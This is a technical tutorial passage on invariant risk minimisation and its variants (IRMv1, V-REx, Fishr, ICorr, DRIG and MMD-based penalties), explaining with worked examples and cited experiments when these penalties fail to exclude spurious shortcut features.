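The three-variable example is small enough to solve completely. Let X₁ have variance s, and let

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

with s = 1 in one environment and s = 4 in the other. The predictor is f = aX₁ + bX₂. Writing m for a + b, its risk under squared error is

R = s[(1 − m)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

ERM minimises the sum of the two risks, 5[(1 − m)² + (1 − b)²] + 2b². The minimum is at m = 1 and b = 5/7, which gives the predictor 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂, with risks of 0.59 and 0.84. The predictor X₁ has risks of 1 and 4, so it looks far worse on the training data.

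The gradient that IRMv1 squares is

g = 2E[f(f − Y)] = 2{s[m(m − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²}

For the ERM solution, this gradient is 0.61 at s = 1 and −0.61 at s = 4. The best multiplier for the solution's outputs is 0.85 in the first environment and 1.05 in the second. The squared gradients sum to about 0.75. For a model that uses only X₁, both gradients are zero.

Besides X₁, only the predictor that outputs zero for everything has a penalty of zero. If g is zero at both s = 1 and s = 4, subtracting one equation from the other leaves m(m − 1) + b(b − 1) = 0. Substituting this back gives b² = 0, so b = 0 and m is either 1, which gives X₁, or 0, which gives the zero predictor. The task loss rules out the zero predictor because its risks, 2 and 8, are twice those of X₁.

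The objective is 1.43 + 0.75λ for the ERM solution and 5 for X₁, so X₁ has the lower objective once λ exceeds 3.57/0.75, or about 4.8. If X₂'s noise variance rises from 1 to 100 in a new environment with s = 1, the risk of the ERM solution increases to about 51, while that of X₁ stays at 1.

But a λ of 4.8 does not make IRMv1 choose X₁. Other predictors do better than either of them, as solving for the minimum shows:

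| Predictor | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, s = 4 | Penalty | Risk at s = 1 with X₂ noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 51 |
| IRMv1, λ = 4.8: 0.70X₁ + 0.46X₂ | 0.53 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 21 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100: 0.93X₁ + 0.20X₂ | 0.70 | 2.67 | 0.003 | 4.6 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100,000: 1.00X₁ + 0.02X₂ | 0.96 | 3.83 | below 0.000001 | 1.01 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

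The model's use of the shortcut shrinks slowly as λ grows because the penalty is very flat around the correct solution. Starting from X₁ alone, adding a small amount b of X₂ cuts the summed risk by roughly 10b but can add as little as 2b⁴ to the penalty. Some use of the shortcut therefore lowers the total loss at any finite λ, and cutting its coefficient to a tenth takes roughly a thousandfold increase in λ. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a similar problem weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

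The right λ also depends on the units of Y. Rescaling Y by a factor k multiplies the risks by k² and the penalty by k⁴, so the break-even λ changes from 4.8 to 4.8/k². With Y ten times smaller, it is about 480. This may help to explain an odd result in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, in which Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) tested IRMv1 on linear models of the same kind. They drew the true coefficients at random on two scales. IRMv1 beat ERM in every setting on the larger scale and lost to it in every setting on the smaller one. They themselves suggest that IRMv1 does worse when the true solution is far in size from the dummy classifier.

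For linear regression, a penalty can also treat each feature separately. IRMv1's gradient multiplies each feature's coefficient by that feature's correlation with the prediction error and sums the results, so positive and negative terms can cancel. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) builds on a penalty by Fan and colleagues that separately counts each feature that has a nonzero coefficient and correlates with the error in any environment. In the worked example, the ERM solution's errors are uncorrelated with X₁ in both environments but correlate with X₂ negatively in one and positively in the other, so this penalty comes entirely from X₂.

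### The founding experiment

The coloured digits were the first test of IRMv1 on images, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment dates from 2019 and used a small network. With a quarter of the labels flipped and the link between colour and label reversed in the test, the scores were:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
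| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 closed about nine-tenths of the gap between ERM and the grey-image model. To see how invariant the IRMv1 model was, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit. The curves for the different environments were much closer together than under ERM, but still separated at extreme logits, possibly because few examples fall there.

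The result depends heavily on how many labels are flipped. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found that, with almost no flipped labels, ERM kept up with IRM without using the environment labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, ERM's accuracy fell much faster than IRM's. When networks were trained for four times as long, ERM memorised the wrong labels, while IRM mostly did not. This is a little surprising, because a network that memorises every label has zero loss in every environment, so the penalty doesn't rule it out.

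The penalty weight also came from a search over 50 random settings. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues later compared the methods on a benchmark version of the digits. They chose settings using only data that resembled the training data. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%.

### V-REx: equal risks

Chen and colleagues put these penalties into one general form. The software computes some statistic of the model in each environment, and the penalty grows as the statistics depart from what an invariant model would produce. IRMv1 uses the gradient with respect to the dummy classifier. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed using the risk itself. Their method, V-REx, is

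minimise:  Σₑ Rᵉ + λ · variance of the risks R¹, …, Rᵐ

This penalty needs no dummy classifier and no derivative inside the loss. It can worsen the result in the easiest environment to bring the risks closer together, which makes sense if the differences between environments might grow.

The coloured digits show this exactly. The test environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, is eight times the 80% environment minus seven times the 90% one, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. Risks are averages over the data, so they combine in the same way:

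test risk = 8R₈₀ − 7R₉₀ = R₈₀ + 7(R₈₀ − R₉₀)

The colour-only classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.51 in the 80% training environment and 0.34 in the other. In the test environment, its loss rises from 0.51 by about seven times that gap, to 1.72. The shape-only classifier has no gap, so its loss stays at 0.56. Equal training risks protect a model in this way if the new environment extends the differences between the training environments, as Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume.

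They also proved that equal risks can identify causes in a linear system. If the environments include three different interventions on each input, only the true causal coefficients give the same risk in every environment. Any other predictor could have equal risks only at intervention values that solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of errors to match between environments, whereas this result requires only their average size to match. It still assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y and that no environment changes how Y is generated, including its noise.

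On the coloured digits with IRM's settings, V-REx reached 68.7%, slightly above IRM's 66.9%. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on a recommender system that learns from several kinds of user behaviour, compared IRMv1 and two alternatives and also found that V-REx worked best. The paper attributes this partly to V-REx being easier to optimise.

### Fishr: equal spread of gradients

Other penalties compare how the environments pull on the network's weights during training. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example. For every weight, they take the variance of these gradients within an environment. The penalty is

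average over environments of ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

where vₑ is the list of variances in environment e and v̄ is the average list. To save memory, Fishr usually does this only for the weights of the final layer.

The final layer of a binary classifier shows what the penalty compares. The gradient for the bias, the constant added to the output, is p − y. The average square of that is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so this part of Fishr is V-REx with a different loss. The gradient for the weight on feature k is (p − y)zₖ, whose square is the squared error weighted by zₖ². If the features are all 0 or 1, Fishr therefore compares the model's errors among the examples that have each feature, as well as its errors overall. Two environments with the same total error can still differ here. (The argument uses average squares, which match variances only when the average gradient is near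 zero, as it is towards the end of training.)

Ramé and colleagues also wanted to match the curvature of the loss across environments, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Computing curvature directly takes a lot of computation, but the gradient variances are a good substitute. On the coloured digits, the vectors of gradient variances and curvatures pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.996. Under Fishr, the squared difference between the environments' risks fell from 0.01 to about 0.000004, and the difference in curvature fell by a factor of about a thousand.

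They then ran all the penalties with the settings tuned for IRM, averaging over ten runs:

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr, final layer only | 71.0% | 69.5% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr, all except the final layer | 65.6% | 73.8% |

The last row has the highest test score, but it shouldn't count as the best result. A model that ignored colour would score about the same in training and in the test. This one scored eight points higher in the test, where the link between colour and label is reversed, so it probably relied on that reversed link to some extent. Krueger and colleagues warn about the same pattern in their experiments. The other penalties differ little from each other compared with their gap to ERM.

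A simpler test in the Fishr paper shows how much a model can still rely on shortcuts after training with the penalty. The data have one stable feature and three unstable ones. ERM gave the stable feature a weight of 2.8 and the unstable ones 3.3, 3.3 and 0, and its accuracy fell from 97% in training to 57% in the test. Fishr gave the stable feature a weight of 2.0 and the unstable ones 1.2, 1.2 and 0, and its accuracy was 93% in both. Fishr reduced the weights of the two unstable features that ERM had used until the stable feature had the largest weight, but it did not remove them.

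### When the penalties disagree

On the coloured digits, all three penalties favour shape over colour, because shape is equally reliable in both training environments. The penalties can give different results when one environment is simply harder to predict than another.

The worked example is such a case, since the noise in Y has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The difference between the two risks is 3[(1 − m)² + (1 − b)²], which is zero only when m = 1 and b = 1. That predictor is X₂ alone, the shortcut. A larger λ in V-REx therefore moves the model away from X₁, past the ERM solution and towards a predictor whose risk would be 100 if X₂'s noise variance rose to 100. Fishr also treats X₁ as the less stable feature. These are the penalties before multiplication by λ, with normally distributed noise and with Fishr applied to a bias and a scale on the output:

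| Penalty | X₁ alone | ERM solution | X₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0 | 0.75 | 8 |
| V-REx | 2.25 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Fishr | 936 | 74 | 144 |

Krueger and colleagues reached the same conclusion about V-REx algebraically and confirmed it in simulations. When the noise in the target varied between environments, the mean squared error in the shortcut's coefficients was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in the shortcut varied instead, the error was 0.008 for V-REx and 0.001 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk before comparing the risks didn't solve the problem and made the second case much worse.

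IRM tolerates the extra noise in the regression example because that noise leaves the average of Y at each value of X₁ unchanged. Mislabelling in a yes-or-no task does change the average. If annotators get 10% of the labels wrong at one hospital and 30% at another, the best logits for a classifier that detects the disease perfectly are ±2.2 at the first and ±0.85 at the second. No single scale is right for both, so IRMv1 penalises that classifier too.

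V-REx works better than IRM under *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs differs between environments but the relation between input and label does not. A model that uses every input is then already invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct. V-REx still has an effect, because environments with harder inputs have higher risk, and it pushes the model to improve there. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of the coloured digits that combined the colour shortcut with an imbalance in the classes, the digits or the shades of colour. V-REx beat IRM in all three, but both methods were fragile when the imbalance was severe. Out of 340 random settings, none got IRM above chance, while V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three versions.

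V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, which does harm when the risk is higher in some environments because their data is noisier. The penalty is the same whether the model has learned too little or the labels are unpredictable, so training may equalise the risks by making predictions worse in every environment.

The penalties can have little effect early in training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a simple model whose coefficient is the product of two weights. The lowest-order terms in IRMv1's penalty are fourth order in those weights, and the same is true of V-REx's penalty if the environments have equal risk when the model predicts zero. The part of the task loss that rewards a useful feature is second order, so it dominates while the weights are small. The task loss therefore determines which features the model starts to learn, and the penalties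 have to correct that selection afterwards.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proposes a penalty that tolerates different noise levels because it compares errors within each environment instead of between environments. The penalty is zero when the mean squared error within each environment is the same at every value of the prediction, even if one environment has larger errors throughout. In the worked example, X₁ has zero penalty because its error is 1 at every prediction in the first environment and 4 at every prediction in the second. X₂ alone is penalised because its errors grow as the prediction moves away from zero. The method still needs varied environments, since a predictor that uses the shortcut might have constant error in one of them by chance.

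## When the invariance penalty fails, and proposed repairs

In the worked example with X₁ and X₂, IRMv1 could identify the true cause from two environments, given a large enough λ, but that example had one shortcut, a linear model and unlimited data. With more shortcuts, larger networks or different kinds of noise, the penalty can allow a model to rely on a shortcut, or even favour a model that does.

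### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The relevant features follow the same normal distribution in every environment, with mean yμ. The shortcut features are also normally distributed, but their mean and variance depend on the environment. The input is a one-to-one function of all these features, and the data are unlimited. If that function, the representation and the classifier are all linear, then under mild conditions on how the environments differ, IRM's best solution uses only relevant features if and only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions.

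The proof works because several shortcuts whose strengths vary between environments can have a sum that is equally predictive in every training environment. Suppose colour and texture each have variance 1, and their mean strengths are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other. Their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both, which satisfies IRM's constraint. This classifier predicts the label correctly 98% of the time, compared with 84% for one using a relevant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Minimising the task loss therefore favours using the sum. If both shortcuts reverse in a new environment, the classifier is right only 2% of the time.

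A third training environment in which both strengths are 1 would show that the sum varies, because its mean there is 2. No other combination of colour and texture has the same mean in all three environments. Each additional environment removes one more dimension of such combinations, so removing them all takes one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions. Photographs could easily have dozens of shortcut dimensions, but few datasets come from dozens of hospitals.

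*Invariant-feature subspace recovery* uses the same geometry directly. It averages the inputs of one class within each environment. The relevant features contribute equally to every average, so any difference between two averages comes from the shortcuts. With one more environment than shortcut dimensions, these differences span all the shortcut directions. The method removes those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) proves that the method finds the best invariant predictor in Rosenfeld's linear model. The method needs only a standard matrix decomposition, whereas IRM's objective is non-convex, so its training can get stuck.

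A variant compares covariances instead of averages. Within a class, the covariance of the inputs changes between environments only along the shortcut directions, so two environments are enough if the shortcuts' variance differs between them. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extended the method of averages to several classes, each of which adds its own differences between environments. With 20 shortcut dimensions and ten classes, three environments are enough instead of 21. The number of environments is therefore a limit on IRM and similar methods, and methods that use other statistics of the same data can need fewer.

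Pixels are not a linear function of shape and background, so Wang and colleagues applied the method to the hidden-layer activations of trained networks. This raised worst-group accuracy for networks trained by ERM, IRM and group DRO, among others. The proof doesn't apply to this use, because a network's activations aren't guaranteed to be linear in the relevant and shortcut features.

### Invariance that holds only on the training data

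For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. They draw a ball in the space of shortcut features around the centre of each class in each training environment. The representation contains only the relevant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the predictor is the ERM solution.

With many shortcut dimensions, almost all the training data falls inside the balls. With 100 dimensions of variance 1, for instance, an example usually lies about 10 units from its centre, and at most about four examples in a million fall outside balls of radius 14. The IRM penalty is proportional to the square of the fraction outside, so it is negligible. But if a new environment's centres are 20 units from all the old ones, almost none of its examples fall inside a ball, so the model uses the shortcuts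 on nearly all of them. If the shortcuts' link with the label has also reversed strongly enough, the model can be wrong about 97% of the time. The same construction works against V-REx and other penalties of this kind.

The result shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network that draws balls around its training environments seems contrived. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. It is harder to dismiss the milder concern that a penalty measured on the training data doesn't constrain what a flexible network does with inputs unlike any it has seen.

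### The gap between IRMv1 and full IRM

Kamath and colleagues found that the penalty can fail even with a single shortcut and without a flexible network. They reduced each coloured digit to two bits, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time, and X₂ differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The loss is half the squared error.

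Full IRM allows only two predictors here, 0.8X₁ and the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1's condition is weaker. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, it requires

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

in both environments, where a = 0.8 is the average of X₁Y, and b, the average of X₂Y, is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ = 0, which gives the two predictors that full IRM allows, or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. Putting that value back gives w₂ = ±0.33, so IRMv1 accepts two more predictors, both of which use colour. The losses, calculated from the coefficients, are:

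| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.69X₁ + 0.25X₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM: 0.8X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ: 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As λ grows, IRMv1 selects the predictor with the lowest training loss among the four that pass its test, and this predictor depends on colour more than the ERM solution does. It passes because IRMv1 only tests whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. When shape and colour both indicate 1, the predictor outputs 0.96, slightly above the best value in either environment (0.95 and 0.93). When shape indicates 1 and colour −1, it outputs 0.29, which is too low (the best values are 0.38 and 0.50). Scaling up would reduce the second error but worsen the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. Fully refitting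 the classifier in each environment would correct each output separately and show that the best values differ between environments.

Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help, because the gradient is linear in how often colour is wrong, so if it is zero at two values, it is zero at all of them. IRMv1 still selects the bad predictor unless colour is wrong more than about 28% of the time on average. The extra solutions exist only if shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original coloured digits, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so the problem did not appear.

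When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. This failure was milder than the algebra predicts, but it became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-bit model.

They also showed how sensitive the condition is to sampling error. They took a three-environment case that IRMv1 solves correctly and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. Only the zero predictor then met the condition exactly, so a very large λ would produce a useless model.

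Full IRM can itself choose badly between two invariant predictors. In another example from the same paper, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and one unit of either predicts Y equally well in every environment. If X₂ is zero less often than X₁ in training, it gives the lower loss and IRM chooses it. The model then has almost no information about Y in a new environment where X₂ is nearly always zero.

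IRM requires the average label to be the same in every environment at each value of the prediction. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reversed this condition, requiring the average prediction to be the same in every environment at each value of the label. In the two-bit problem, the average prediction for examples labelled 1 is 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other. These are equal only if w₂ = 0, which rules out the unwanted solutions.

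On one version of the coloured digits, the test loss was 1.44 for ERM, 0.69 for IRMv1, 0.64 for the reversed condition and 0.58 for an oracle. A model that always answers "50%" gets a loss of 0.69. On another version, the losses were 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for IRMv1, 0.29 for the reversed condition and 0.24 for the oracle. These are the better scores from two optimisation methods.

However, the reversed condition does not rule out the shortcut in the earlier three-variable example. In both environments, the average of X₂ given Y is Y and the average of X₁ given Y is Y/2, so every combination of the two meets the condition and the penalty has no effect. The penalty can only detect a shortcut whose average at a given label changes between environments.

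### Networks that fit every training example

An *overparameterised* network has enough weights to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Such a network can make the IRMv1 penalty vanish whatever features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* derives this from the fact that a loss can't be negative. Let g be the slope of the risk R as all the outputs are scaled up or down, and let L be the fastest rate at which that slope can change. Moving downhill by g/L lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). Since the risk can't fall below zero,

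g² ≤ 2L · R

IRMv1 penalises g², so a low training loss in an environment means the penalty there is low too. Suppose a network trained on a yes-or-no task gives every training example a logit of 15 in the right direction. The slope g is then about 0.000005, and even a λ of 100,000 adds only about 0.000002 to the loss. V-REx has the same problem, since risks that are all close to zero hardly vary.

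A network may not fit its whole training set, and most of those trained with IRM in the longer coloured-digit runs did not. But a modern network can often do so early in training, after which the penalty has little effect.

The repair in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* squares the slope for each example before averaging, so that overconfidence on some examples can't cancel underconfidence on others. Because this penalty is an ordinary average over the data, the method can also extrapolate it as V-REx extrapolates risks. One version takes the worst case over weighted sums of the environments' penalties, where the weights add to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a lowest allowed weight of −1, this is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller. The other adds a multiple of the penalties' variance to their sum.

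On the coloured digits, the squared slope averages 0.23 in both environments for a classifier that uses only shape. For one that uses only colour, it averages 0.49 and 0.28, which extrapolates to 0.70. So the penalty still favours shape, but when labels are noisy it is no longer zero for the right classifier. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) than other IRM variants on synthetic data and four computer-vision datasets. But if every example has a logit of 15 in the right direction, every squared slope is tiny, and so is the extrapolated penalty. Any gain for large networks must therefore come from how the penalty affects training before the network fits every example.

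### Relevant features that determine the label

Even a small model can reach zero error while relying partly on a shortcut. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is usual for images labelled by people. When labelling a photo of an animal, the annotator looks at the animal, so its shape determines the label and the background adds no information about it.

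In a simplified version of their example, the relevant feature X and the shortcut S are both 0 or 1 during training. X always equals the label, and S usually does. The rule "answer 1 if X + 0.5S is above 0.75" is right on every training example, even when S differs from the label. It therefore has the lowest possible error rate in every training environment, so it satisfies IRM's invariance condition however many of these environments there are. If S takes the value −1 in a new environment, the rule gives the wrong answer whenever X is 1.

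Ahuja and colleagues proved two general results for linear classification of this kind. If the relevant features can take values outside their training range, no algorithm can guarantee good performance, because many boundaries separate the training data equally well and there is no way to tell from the data which is right. If the relevant features stay within that range, ERM already succeeds when new examples contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, but ERM and IRM both fail when the shortcuts take new values.

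Their repair adds an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information (entropy) the representation carries. In the example, if S agrees with X 90% of the time, a representation of both features carries 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for X alone. Both allow perfect classification, so the bottleneck favours X alone. Entropy is hard to optimise directly, so in practice they penalise the variance of the model's outputs, which limits how large the entropy can be. This penalty is added to the IRMv1 objective with its own weight.

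The invariance penalty is still needed alongside the bottleneck. If the label depends on two relevant bits plus some noise, and a single shortcut bit predicts it better, compression alone favours the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the combined objective works in both situations, given enough environments for the noisy one, and recommend it when the developer doesn't know which applies.

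The experiments support the bottleneck more than the combination. These are error rates on two of their synthetic problems:

| | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck and IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features determine the label, 3 environments | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, 6 environments | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Relevant features determine it only partly, 3 environments | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
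| The same, 6 environments | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The combination lost almost all its advantage on the first problem when the number of environments doubled. Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a dataset of natural images and suggest that better tuning would help. For that tuning, the developer would have to set two penalty weights without knowing which matters more.

### Noise that differs between environments

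In regression, label noise that differs between environments can mislead V-REx but not IRMv1. Noise in the relevant feature makes both fail. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, illustrate this feature noise with dogs photographed in snow, which hides part of the animal, and in water, which changes how its coat looks.

They added noise to both features of the two-bit problem, with a mean of 0.2 and variance of 0.01 in one environment and a mean of 0.1 and variance of 0.02 in the other. The best multiple of X₁ is then 0.76 in the first environment and 0.78 in the second, so no single multiple is exactly right for both. As λ tends to infinity, IRMv1 and V-REx both converge to the zero predictor, which has a loss of 0.50 in every environment. IRMv1 reaches it only when λ exceeds about 40 million. Over a wide range of smaller values, the noise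 makes IRMv1 rely more on colour.

Their method, ICorr, penalises the variance between environments of

average of (f − mean of f) · Y

where f is the prediction. Noise that is independent of the label drops out of this average, which leaves 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in one environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ in the other. The two are equal only if w₂ = 0. ICorr's loss on clean test data was 0.18 whether or not colour had reversed, the same as the oracle's. Jin and colleagues also report better results than other methods on several noisy datasets.

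The "correlation" in ICorr is really a covariance, since it isn't divided by the spread of f and Y. In the three-variable example, the covariance of X₁ with Y is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so ICorr would penalise X₁, the true cause. The ordinary correlation with Y is 0.71 in both environments for X₁, but 0.82 and 0.94 for X₂, so penalising differences in correlation would favour X₁. Choosing between these penalties requires knowing what kind of noise differs between the environments.

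### Protection against shifts of bounded size

All these repairs aim for a model that ignores shortcuts completely, which protects it however much the shortcuts change. If the shortcuts change only moderately, ignoring them gives up useful information for no benefit. Anchor regression compromises by protecting a linear model against shifts in the average of the variables up to a size set by γ, the weight the method puts on the environmental part of the error. A later linear method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), also covers changes in variance.

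DRIG compares each environment with a reference environment in which nobody has intervened. With R⁰ for the reference risk and ωₑ for weights that add up to 1, it minimises

R⁰ + γ · Σₑ ωₑ(Rᵉ − R⁰)

At γ = 1 this is a weighted average of the risks, as in ERM. For larger γ, *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) explains that in a linear system, an intervention that adds a shift to some variables raises a predictor's mean squared error in proportion to the shift's mean square. A shift with γ times the mean square of those in training therefore raises the error by γ times as much. The formula equals the worst risk over all shifts up to that size, in the directions that varied during training.

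For example, take the three-variable system with all noise variances equal to 1 as the reference. In a second, equally weighted environment, an intervention adds a random shift of variance 2 to X₂. The method then gives X₂ the coefficient 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the rest, and protects against shifts in X₂ with a variance of up to γ:

| Predictor | Risk, no shift | Risk, shift variance 10 | Risk, shift variance 100 |
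|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (ERM): 0.67X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.56 | 1.67 | 11.7 |
| γ = 10: 0.92X₁ + 0.08X₂ | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| X₁ alone (γ → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the shift's variance is at most 10, the compromise does better than the fully invariant predictor. At a variance of 100, it does worse than the invariant predictor but far better than ERM. The developer has to judge how large the shifts will be, but a wrong guess does less harm than it would under ERM.

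Sola and colleagues extended the guarantee to non-linear data with a method called CIRRL. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, first learns a representation in which the system is linear. DRIG then fits a linear predictor to that representation. This predictor is the best possible against shifts of the chosen size if three conditions hold. The autoencoder must recover the latent variables up to a linear transformation and offset, the noise and shifts must follow normal or similarly symmetric distributions, and the average shift must affect the target only through the latent variables.

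On synthetic data with two latent variables and five training environments, CIRRL had a lower error on shifted data than ERM or IRM, even when the shifts broke the symmetry assumption. IRM did worse than ERM. Sola and colleagues think this may be because the shifts were limited in size.

They also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human cells. The training data had 11,485 unmodified cells and ten sets of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes targeted. The test sets came from cells in which the experimenters had targeted other genes. CIRRL generally had lower errors than ERM and IRM, especially at higher γ, and its performance levelled off once γ passed about 10.

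## Penalising dependence on a labelled attribute

Most of the penalties so far detect a shortcut by how its relation to the label changes between environments. Often the developer already knows the shortcut, such as the patient's sex or the hospital that made the scan, and has its value Z for every training example. A penalty can then measure directly how much the predictions depend on Z, and data from a single environment may be enough. The model never receives Z as a separate input, so nobody has to record it once the model is in use.

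### From counterfactual invariance to a testable condition

Write X(z) for the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues ask of a predictor f is then

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Ordinary data cannot directly show whether a predictor is invariant to Z. But an invariant predictor can use only X*, the part of the input that Z does not affect, so if X* is independent of Z, the predictions must be too. The causal diagram shows whether to expect that independence across all examples or within each label.

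In an anti-causal task such as diagnosis from X-rays, the independence holds within each label. The opaque patch is related to the hospital only through the disease, so among patients with the same diagnosis it carries no information about the hospital.

In the review-helpfulness task, the type of product is a hidden common cause, which Veitch and colleagues assume does not influence X*, the relevant part of the text. X* and tone are then independent across all reviews, but comparing only reviews with the same label would link them. If a thin review got many helpful votes, it is probably a book review, and so probably cheerful. A penalty based on that comparison would therefore penalise a model even if it ignored tone.

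If selection creates a purely spurious link in a causal task, Z is related to X* only through the label, so the comparison within each label is correct again.

Fairness researchers use the same two conditions when Z is a protected attribute such as race. They call independence over all examples *demographic parity* and independence within each label *equalised odds*. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the causal diagram could be used to choose between them, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

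### Maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty needs a distance between two sets of predictions, such as those for men and those for women. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the largest difference in averages that any function ω from a chosen class can produce:

MMD(A, B) = max over ω of [ mean of ω(a) − mean of ω(b) ]

Here a and b are predictions from the two sets. Software does not have to search through the functions. It needs only a *kernel* k, a formula for the similarity of two predictions, and can then estimate the squared distance from samples:

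MMD² = mean of k(a, a′) + mean of k(b, b′) − 2 × mean of k(a, b)

With the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means, so it misses any other difference between the distributions. Suppose a model's score is 0.5 for every man, 0 for half the women and 1 for the other half. The means are equal, so MMD² is zero with the linear kernel, but it is 0.13 with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²). With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Veitch and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel in their experiments.

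For an attribute and a label that are each 0 or 1, the two penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD²( f(X) where Z = 0, f(X) where Z = 1 )

conditional penalty = MMD²( f(X) where Z = 0 and Y = 0, f(X) where Z = 1 and Y = 0 ) + MMD²( f(X) where Z = 0 and Y = 1, f(X) where Z = 1 and Y = 1 )

Training adds λ times one of them to the task loss.

### What the wrong penalty does

Suppose half the examples in an anti-causal task have Z = 1, and the label is 1 for 90% of these but only 10% of the rest. A perfect predictor that ignores Z has mean scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in the two groups, so its marginal penalty with a linear kernel is 0.8² = 0.64. Its conditional penalty is zero, because every example's score equals its label, whatever the value of Z.

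| Predictor | Mean squared error | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, ignores Z | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Uses Z alone (scores 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensates for Z | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 |

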